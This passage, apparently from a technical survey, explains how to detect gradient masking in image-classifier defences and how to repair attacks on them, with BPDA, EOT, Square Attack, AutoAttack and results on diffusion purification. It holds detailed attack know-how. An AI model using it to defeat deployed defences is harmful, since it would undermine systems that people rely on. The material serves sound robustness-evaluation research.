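| FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
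| Feature scattering | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

Gomes classifies the last four models as masking their gradients. Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates during otherwise ordinary training. The last two models are published defences. The accuracies come in steps of half a point or a whole point, which suggests samples of 100 to 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

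### One-step attacks beat iterative ones

The evaluator runs FGSM and PGD on the same images with the same epsilon. PGD should fool the model on more of them, because it can correct its direction as the gradient changes. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

This happened on a ballot network trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles. At an epsilon of 64/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 50%, while PGD and Auto-PGD left it at 100%. At 255/255, which allows any change, FGSM reduced it to 0% and the iterative attacks still left it at 100%. The result is alarming. It is also puzzling, because this network's gradient was zero at the first step for every image, which should have stopped FGSM too. The two experiments probably differed in some implementation detail.

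The FGSM-trained network in the table passes this check because FGSM leaves it with 77% accuracy and PGD, the iterative attack, leaves it with 0%. It passes even though the gradient at each image is a very poor guide for an attack. Gomes therefore adds his own check, which treats a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as a sign of masking. This check would catch the FGSM-trained network, but it would also flag the undefended network, where the gap is 43 points and PGD succeeds easily.

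### Black-box attacks beat white-box ones

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and also use the gradients. If a black-box attack does better than PGD at the same epsilon, the gradients must be making PGD less effective. The black-box attack can query the model, as SPSA does, or transfer adversarial examples from another model.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of hidden gradients in a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image with a learned method called Hyperprior before classifying it. The defence classified 78.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and PGD through the whole defence at 16/255 reduced this only to 76.9%. The researchers then attacked the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the compression step would. The resulting images reduced the full defence's accuracy to 7.0%.

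A weak black-box attack can miss hidden gradients. On the feature-scattering model, accuracy was 67.0% under SPSA, almost the same as the 67.5% under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. RobustBench flags a result as possibly flawed when AutoAttack's query-based attack does better than its gradient-based ones. They argue that this flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, because searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

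Small samples can also cause false alarms. A network that Gomes trained with PGD at 16/255 kept 36% accuracy under SPSA and 38% under PGD. Chance could easily produce a two-point difference on so few images, and Gomes does not count this model as masking its gradients. It helps to run both attacks on the same images and look at the ones that only the black-box attack fooled.

### Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success

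In this test, the evaluator raises epsilon until every valid image is allowed and gives PGD enough steps to move each pixel across its whole range. The attack should then reduce accuracy to zero, because it could replace each image with one from another class. On a ballot network whose training data included ambiguous marks, accuracy at an epsilon of 255/255 was still 16.6% under PGD with cross-entropy loss and 64.4% under Auto-PGD.

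Of the four masked models in the table, only adversarial interpolation fails this test. It keeps 4% accuracy without a limit on epsilon, while the others fall to zero. Gradients that are misleading near the image may still be good enough for the attack further away. These results weaken Räber and colleagues' argument that robustness at a small epsilon is more likely to be genuine if the model fails at a large one. The feature-scattering model falls to 0% without a limit, yet PGD overstated its robust accuracy at 8/255 by at least 28.5 points.

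The test also produces failures that are hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six published robust models, using ten images for each. The attack failed on between two and ten of the images, depending on the model and the loss, and they concluded that the evaluations of all six models were unreliable. For one of the six, which Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, Auto-PGD failed on three or four of the ten images. But when Gomes ran ordinary PGD without a limit on the same defence, accuracy fell to 0%, so the failure probably came from the way Auto-PGD behaves without a limit. When an unbounded attack fails, the evaluator has to repair the attack before drawing any conclusion about the model.

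### Random sampling finds what the gradients miss

The evaluator takes the images on which PGD failed, draws at least 100,000 random points from the perturbation set around each, and runs the model on them. Finding an adversarial example this way suggests that the model is hiding its gradients, because random sampling should not succeed where PGD failed.

A successful random guess is strong evidence that the gradient attack is failing, but finding none is very weak evidence that the model is robust. If adversarial examples fill a fraction $p$ of the set, $n$ random draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of at least one hit in 100,000 draws requires $p$ to be at least about 0.00003, and adversarial examples usually fill a far smaller fraction.

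A linear model shows how small the fraction can be. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of size $w$. The worst allowed change moves the score by $3072\,\epsilon w$. Uniform random noise typically moves it by only $32\,\epsilon w$ (one standard deviation), because most of the changes cancel out. If the margin is a tenth of the worst-case change, FGSM fools the model, but a random draw succeeds less than once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If such a model had a rounding step that hid its gradients, it would pass the sampling test.

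Randomised defences can fail this test by chance, as they can under a long attack, so the evaluator should classify each apparent adversarial example several more times before counting it.

### A larger epsilon does not help

The evaluator repeats the attack at several values of epsilon and plots the accuracy, which should fall as epsilon grows and eventually reach zero. On the ballot network trained with ambiguous marks, accuracy under PGD was exactly 16.6% at all six values from 4/255 to 255/255. On another ballot network, accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. The sign of hidden gradients is less obvious for adversarial interpolation, where doubling epsilon lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 70.0%, compared with a drop from 29.5% to 8.0% for the PGD-trained model.

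A flat stretch in the curve of accuracy against epsilon can reflect a model's real robustness. Auto-PGD left a linear ballot classifier with 50.0% accuracy at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and 49.9% at 32/255, before accuracy dropped to 0% at 64/255. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient everywhere, so masking is an unlikely cause. Half of the test images were blank bubbles, and the smallest epsilon was enough to make the classifier label all of them as marks. Nearly all the filled bubbles needed a change of more than 32/255 to be misclassified. Plotting accuracy separately for each class would show this difference.

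A curve can have the right shape and still be far too high. Räber and colleagues tested CRDR, a compression method with an adjustable setting for how realistic the reconstructed images look. The table gives its accuracy at the high-realism setting.

| PGD steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

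Under an attack with only ten steps, accuracy falls steadily as epsilon grows, as expected. But at an epsilon of 4/255, this attack overstates robust accuracy by at least 17 points.

### Measuring how misleading the gradients are

The warning signs mostly show only whether a model masks its gradients. Gomes looked for measures that would show how much masking there is and take less computation than a strong attack. Two of them use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

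The first measure compares the change that FGSM makes to an image with the change that ten-step PGD makes. If both attacks change every pixel by the maximum allowed, a similarity of 0.72 means that they agree on the direction for 86% of pixels, and 0.07 means 53%. The second measure, PGD collinearity, compares the directions of consecutive PGD iterations to see how much the attack changes direction. Gomes also measured linearisation error, which uses the gradient at the image to predict the class score at a changed image, then divides the size of the prediction's error by the size of the actual score.

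| Training | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.9 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.3 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.0 |

Gomes prefers the two similarity measures, which separate the PGD-trained network clearly from the four masked ones. But the network with no defence scores as badly as the worst of the masked networks, and PGD fools it on every image. A low similarity is therefore suspicious only in a model that appears to resist PGD. Typical values also differ between architectures, so the evaluator needs a robust model of the same architecture for comparison. Gomes supports the measures by showing that they correlate with the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy.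 This is weak support, because the first measure itself compares FGSM and PGD.

PGD can succeed even when the linearisation error is high. In the one-number example earlier, extrapolating from the slope at zero gives a margin of −5 at $d=1$, where the true margin is 1. That is an error of 6 on this scale, yet PGD with a step of 0.25 found an adversarial example from both starting points.

An evaluator can also compute the gradient at the image and at a random point nearby, and compare the two directions. If they don't align, a large step along either gradient is unreliable. Models trained with single-step attacks can lose this alignment abruptly during training.

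Loss curves can reveal the sharp peak that Gomes found, but two models with similar curves may differ in robustness, as Durgule's clothing classifiers did. Averaging the curves over many images can also hide a minority on which the attack gets stuck, so the evaluator should plot the curves for some images individually.

The Hyperprior defence kept 77.8% accuracy after 400 steps of PGD at 16/255, while every other defence in the same experiment fell below 2%. As a control, Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through the compression step with a random vector and ran the attack again. Accuracy was 76.6%, slightly lower than with the real gradient, so the real gradient gave the attack essentially no useful information. When they computed the gradient through a second network trained to imitate the compression, the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

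### Checking the attack for known failures

Pintor and colleagues inspect the attack as it runs. They define six indicators, each of which detects one known kind of attack failure.

| Indicator | It signals a failure when |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient at the image is zero or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more on average at random points very close to the image |
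| Silent success | the attack's last point fails to fool the model but an earlier one succeeded |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps contributed 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | the adversarial example fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | an attack with no limit on epsilon fails |

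For unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001. The variability is

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

To check for incomplete optimisation, the evaluator tracks the best loss found so far. If the last ten steps contributed 0.03 of a total improvement of 1.5, or 2%, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

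To save computation, Pintor and colleagues test for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before running the full attack, because either problem would make the full run pointless. After the run, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fix whatever they find, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of the checks has found a problem, they try it on a few images without limiting the size of the perturbation.

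They applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | After repairing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
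| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% |

The failures had different causes. Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that the gradient calculation breaks down. The ensemble-diversity evaluation used too few PGD steps, and increasing them from ten to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. The evaluation of k-winners-take-all, a network whose loss fluctuates sharply between neighbouring points, set off four indicators, including silent success on 23% of the images. Silent success happens because the attack returns its last point instead of its best one, a flaw that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

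The controls were an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired on either under 100-step PGD. This is encouraging, but two models are too few to establish how often the indicators raise false alarms. Most of the seven defences were already known to have flawed evaluations, so the experiment shows that the indicators recognise familiar failures, but not how well they would detect new kinds.

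### Why passing every check is not proof

Athalye and colleagues warn that their five signs may not cover every case of masking. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find bugs but can't show that a program has none. These checks can miss a problem that makes all the attacks fail in the same way, because they compare one attack with another or look for a familiar fault in a single attack.

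A model can show none of the five signs of hidden gradients and still not be robust on an image. This happens if the model gives wrong answers only in one small pocket of the perturbation set and the loss gradient everywhere else in the set points away from it. FGSM and PGD both miss the pocket, and so does a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries. Random sampling almost never hits the pocket because the pocket is so small. A larger epsilon lets the attack reach images that actually belong to other classes, so accuracy falls steadily as epsilon grows and reaches zero when the perturbation is unbounded.

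The feature-scattering model comes close to this in practice. PGD beat FGSM on it, SPSA did not do meaningfully better than PGD, accuracy fell somewhat when epsilon doubled, and the unbounded attack succeeded completely. The model's similarity scores were well above those of the FGSM-trained network. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, gave the clearest evidence that PGD had overstated the model's accuracy.

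The results for CRDR, the adjustable compression method, should be read with similar caution. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions make a model more robust and do not merely mask its gradients. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 19.2% at the high-realism setting and 7.7% at the low one. To check for masking, they also measured the standard deviation of the loss around the attacked images, which was 0.32 at high realism, 0.33 at low realism and 0.05 for the classifier alone. Since the loss was about equally irregular at both settings, masking probably doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. But the loss was about six times as irregular as for the classifier alone, and accuracy at high realism was still falling slightly between 200 and 400 steps. An attack better suited to an irregular loss might therefore lower accuracy at both settings.

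## How to repair the attack when the gradients are useless

Once the warning signs show that PGD is failing, the evaluator has to find the cause, because the repair depends on it. Most repairs keep PGD and change only how it gets its gradient.

### From the symptom to the remedy

The evaluator starts by running ordinary PGD through the complete defence, including any step that cleans the image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, advise staying as close to this as possible, because the failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. The evaluator then changes only the part of the attack that isn't working.

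| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | A step such as rounding has no useful derivative | Use a smooth stand-in on the backward pass |
| The gradient is zero although every step has a derivative | The scores are too large for the number format, or a step is numerically unstable | Change the loss, or remove the step if it does nothing |
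| Two gradients at the same image differ | The defence makes random choices | Average the gradient over many choices |
| The gradient is vanishingly small or enormous | The defence runs a long loop | Reparameterise, or use a stand-in for the whole loop |
| The loss jumps between neighbouring points | The network is discontinuous | Average over nearby points, or search without gradients |
| The attack fools a simplified model but not the defence | The attack left out part of the defence | Put the missing part back on the forward pass |

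One defence in the Tramèr study ended by computing log(exp($y$)). Mathematically this equals $y$, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing it let the attack break the defence. Attacks on other defences need several repairs at once. After each repair, the evaluator should rerun the checks for hidden gradients.

### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives of each step together. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defence in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a differentiable approximation.

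Let $g$ be the troublesome step, $h$ a smooth function that gives similar outputs, and $L(u)$ the loss when the classifier receives $u$. The attack uses

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \;\approx\; J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. Many defences clean an image while changing it very little, so $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker can then take $h(x)=x$, which makes $J_h$ the identity matrix. In practice this means computing the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applying it to the original one.

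Suppose an image has one pixel, $x=0.52$, and epsilon is 0.1. The defence rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth, $u$, and the classifier's margin is $5.3-10u$. The pixel rounds to 0.5, so the margin is 0.3 and the model is right. The true gradient is zero, because a tiny change to $x$ doesn't change $u$. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient and uses the classifier's slope of −10, so the attack increases $x$ to lower the margin. With steps of 0.02, the first step reaches 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The second reaches 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the margin falls to −0.7 and the model is wrong.

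An attack that left out the rounding and stopped at its first success would stop at 0.54, which fools the simplified model but not the real defence, so the forward pass has to include the real rounding step. Individual BPDA updates are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more of them.

BPDA works less well when the stand-in is a poor match. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how much different cleaning steps change unmodified images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression left them nearly unchanged, so the identity was a good stand-in. Cleaning with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, changed them considerably, and BPDA with the identity was much less effective. The evaluator can train a closer imitation, as Räber and colleagues did for the Hyperprior defence, or compute the real gradient if possible.

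### Averaging over random choices

If a defence transforms the image at random, an attack on one transformation may not work on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) increases the average loss over all of them. Writing $t$ for a random transformation,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

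At every step, the attack draws $n$ new transformations and averages their gradients. In the earlier example, where a single gradient had the correct sign 54% of the time, averaging 20 gradients raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

The attack needs to draw new transformations at each step because it can overfit to a fixed set. One defence from 2018 randomly enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image and pads it at a random position to 331 by 331, which gives about 12,500 possible patterns. Its developers attacked a small fixed group of these patterns and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed-group attack had overfitted to its patterns, and that EOT, which sampled from all the possible patterns, reduced accuracy to zero.

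Averaging gradients over random choices can cancel them out. If half the choices give a pixel a gradient of 3 and the other half give −3, the average is zero, although the attack could succeed against either half. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this a gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer* and attack only the more vulnerable random choices.

EOT also can't fix an attack that optimises the wrong objective. A defence called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the noise changes the class scores in an unusual way. PGD with EOT produced adversarial examples that withstood the noise, but the model was abnormally confident about them, and the defence rejected most of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the attacked image to match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. With EOT applied to this objective, every image fooled the classifier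 and the defence detected none, although its developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

### Searching where the gradient is usable

Some defences run an optimisation loop that replaces the image with a similar one from a restricted set, such as the images that a generator can produce. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop by searching the restricted set directly. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

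$$x=h(z), \qquad g(h(z))=h(z)$$

The attack then adjusts $z$ using the gradient of $L(h(z))$.

For example, suppose a defence uses a long loop to find the nearest image whose two pixels are equal. The attacker can write every such image as $h(z)=(z,z)$. If the classifier's margin on an image with pixels $(u_1,u_2)$ is $4.2-3u_1-5u_2$, the image (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.2. The slope with respect to $z$ is −8, so raising $z$ to 0.53 lowers the margin to −0.04. The loop leaves (0.53, 0.53) unchanged because its pixels are already equal.

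The method relies on the loop doing what its designers intended. Defense-GAN replaces an image of a digit with the closest image that a generator $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched for a $z$ that minimised

$$\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets its weight. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, needing changes only about 1.5 times as large as for the undefended classifier. But these didn't fool the real defence. Its search for the closest image is imperfect, so it moved the adversarial examples to different points. The researchers had to fall back on BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

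### Attacks that need no gradient from the target

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, so it can work even if the target has no usable gradient. Its success depends on how similar the two models are. Sharing an architecture isn't enough, as Mądry and colleagues' experiment with an independently trained copy showed. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claimed accuracy under attack of less than about 50%. Transfer attacks work best when the attacker can build a nearly identical model that is easier to attack.

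Random search queries the target model itself. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does this using only the model's class scores.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and for each colour channel choose a random sign.
3. Set the change inside the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ accordingly, and clip to valid pixel values.
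4. Keep the new image if its margin is lower. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2 with gradually smaller squares until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

If the square initially covers 5% of a 32-by-32 image, its side is 7 pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the covered share eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. This lets it make large changes early on and then refine them with smaller squares.

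Unlike the random sampling test, Square Attack keeps every improvement, so it can lower the margin a little at a time instead of relying on a single draw to get nearly everything right. It only compares scores, so rounding steps and misleading gradients don't affect it directly. Noise from a random defence can make a useless change look helpful, so Croce and Hein average the loss over 20 classifications before accepting a change. Square Attack needs many queries, and on most of the CIFAR-10 models they tested it was weaker than the best gradient attack.

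### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines three gradient attacks with Square Attack, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance. The last column shows, for each attack, the largest gap over 49 models between the accuracy under that attack and the accuracy under the best of the four.

| Attack | Search | What it covers | Largest gap |
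|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 100 steps from one start, any wrong class | Models with well-behaved gradients, including random ones | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Overconfident models, and images with several competing wrong classes | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, seeking the smallest change | Some models on which raising a loss fails | 59 points |
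| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | Models with useless gradients | 70 points |

The targeted DLR loss for a wrong class $t$ is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. It therefore needs at least four classes.

For defences that make random choices, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step and use untargeted losses. They leave out FAB because its adversarial examples are so close to the boundary between classes that a small random variation can make them fail.

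### What the repairs did to published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of these only Defense-GAN withstood the repaired attacks even partly. The table lists five of the seven.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original evaluation | After the repair | Repair |
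|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Tested only with a single gradient step | 0% | EOT |
| Input randomisation | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | over 95% for the strongest model | 55% | BPDA |

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in each layer. The researchers defeated it by averaging ten gradients per step, after fixing a division by numbers close to zero. They also tried a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10%, so lucky random draws don't explain the result. Under the same rule, accuracy with input randomisation fell to 0%.

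PixelDefend reports a range of accuracies because it tests several classifiers and values of epsilon. The 46% is for an ordinary network at an epsilon of about 8/255. The paper dismissed attacks on the complete defence because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, but BPDA avoided both problems.

The other two defences were thermometer encoding, which changes how the network represents pixels, and a detector that measures how far an image lies from its neighbours. The detector's developers had not proposed it as a defence. It accepted 98% of unmodified images and 97% of adversarial examples that made the classifier highly confident, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

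Later the same year, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested two defences in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the noise this creates. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser cleans the image with a neural network. Both defences' accuracy fell to 0% on ImageNet at an epsilon of 4/255, a smaller limit than their developers had used. The attack on Pixel Deflection required BPDA, but ordinary PGD through the whole defence was enough for the denoiser because it was differentiable.

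The denoiser's developers had tested it against attackers who knew the classifier but didn't know that a denoiser was in front of it. They acknowledged that others would call such attacks "oblivious", but still described their evaluation as white-box. Athalye and Carlini replied that resisting such attackers is of little practical use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and that even black-box attackers may know which defence they face. Their objection is convincing because a white-box claim covers the whole system, including the denoiser. The developers' accuracy figures may still be correct for an unaware attacker.

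### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defence after learning exactly how it works. By 2020 nearly all developers tested their defences this way, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only existing techniques. They concluded that many developers had reused attacks that broke earlier defences and had not adapted them to their own.

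The k-winners-take-all defence illustrates how to adapt an attack. In each layer, the network keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the loss jumps. The developers tested an adversarially trained version with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, and claimed 50.0% accuracy at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin close to the image and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, which meant each gradient described only its own stretch. So at each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. The modified attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100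 steps.

Adversarial training alone would have given a more robust model. The weak attack used in training did not find the real adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

### Purification with diffusion models

Defences that clean images with diffusion models combine several of these problems. They add random noise to the incoming image to drown out any adversarial change, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps:

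$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more of it. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists the obstacles for an attacker as vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

Evaluators responded by using more computation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples per step. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest on the backward pass. This attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure, a widely studied purification defence, to 45.83%.

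In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in earlier code that recomputed results in this way. Some programs rounded values so that the backward pass used slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others averaged too few gradients, or left out one of the routes by which the image affects the output. Correcting the gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from a previously reported 62.11% to 48.05%, even though the new attack took only ten steps.

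Kassis and colleagues also changed how to count a success. Earlier tests usually purified the finished adversarial example once and classified the result, so the outcome depended partly on chance. They instead purified each image ten times and scored the answers in two ways, by requiring all ten to be right and by taking a majority vote. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure and for GDMP, which steers the purified image towards the original.

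| Gradient | DiffPure, all ten right | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten right | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.06% | 91.02% | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Full gradient, earlier code | 36.91% | not reported | 31.05% | not reported |
| Full gradient, corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The earlier full-gradient attack was PGD, while the corrected one was AutoAttack, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. The DiffHammer attack gives a cleaner comparison. It left DiffPure with 22.66% robust accuracy in its original code and 10.16% with corrected gradients.

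Requiring ten right answers is strict, because a defence that makes random choices occasionally errs even without an attack. The attack also checks after each of its 100 steps, so the defence has up to 1,000 chances to fail. Kassis and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that an attacker such as a spammer can resubmit the same image many times. The rule is reasonable for systems that allow this, but a majority vote better measures whether the adversarial change itself works. Under majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy is 39.45%, which is far below its original claims but well above zero.

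Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the defence's random choices in advance and found that purification then did little to remove the adversarial changes. A white-box attacker normally knows how the defence makes its random choices but not what they will be, so this experiment explains the robustness but does not disprove it.

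Kassis and colleagues argue that the noise-removing network in a diffusion defence is open to attack, and that a gradient through the whole defence steers the network towards harmful outputs. This challenges defenders' earlier argument that a diffusion model moves any image back towards natural ones, which the classifier handles well. Kassis and colleagues' theorem describes what such an attack optimises, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed within a given epsilon, so the evidence that it works comes mostly from their experiments.

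Their most striking case is MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Computing the gradient through this guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. The developers' attack therefore had no meaningful gradient, and they reported 92.67% accuracy. With the gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote.

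Kassis and colleagues also made smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. These changes left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy under a majority vote, but the result doesn't refute its L-infinity claim because the changes lie outside that perturbation set. *TARO* (2026) reports that its own purification method resists such changes much better than DiffPure. Part of the evidence is a transfer attack from a version of DiffPure, which is a weak test of a different defence, so the claim needs to be tested with independent adaptive attacks.

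### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

A fixed suite such as AutoAttack is useful because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill or motivation. Croce and Hein observe that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had produced poor evaluations. Without any tuning, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random choices, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the accuracy was 0.03 points higher than under an attack that used much more computation. Because everyone runs the same attacks, the results are also easier to compare.

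Tramèr and colleagues argue that evaluators can't automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network to 18.50%, while their own attack reduced it to 0.16%. A fixed suite like AutoAttack also has no suitable loss for a defence that rejects suspicious images. A developer could defeat the suite by adding a rounding step, which disables PGD, to a model on which Square Attack and FAB already do badly.

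Newer general attacks can also outperform a fixed suite. In the literature review *AUTO-ART*, independent researcher Talluri (2026) cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by handling the two terms of the margin loss separately.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. How much more testing a defence needs depends on what it does when classifying an image. Adversarial training produces an ordinary network with no added mechanism for an attack to bypass, so a fixed suite of attacks usually gives a good estimate of its robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive evaluation, but adds that the protection doesn't carry over to other threat models.

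Testing a defence that adds cleaning, randomness or detection requires an adaptive attack, but not necessarily a complicated one. On GDMP, the specially designed DiffHammer attack left 25.39% accuracy under a majority vote, even with corrected gradients. Standard AutoAttack, using the same gradients, lowered accuracy to 16.8%.

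## Defences trained on single-step attacks

Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples for every batch of images, so most of its computation goes into the gradients those examples require. FGSM needs only one gradient per example, which makes it attractive for large networks and datasets. Networks trained on FGSM examples can withstand FGSM almost perfectly and still fail completely under PGD.

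### The first large-scale tests

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial examples made against the current network. They drew a new epsilon for each example, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained at one fixed epsilon became robust only to that value.

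Their training attack was a targeted version of FGSM. It takes one full-size step towards the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

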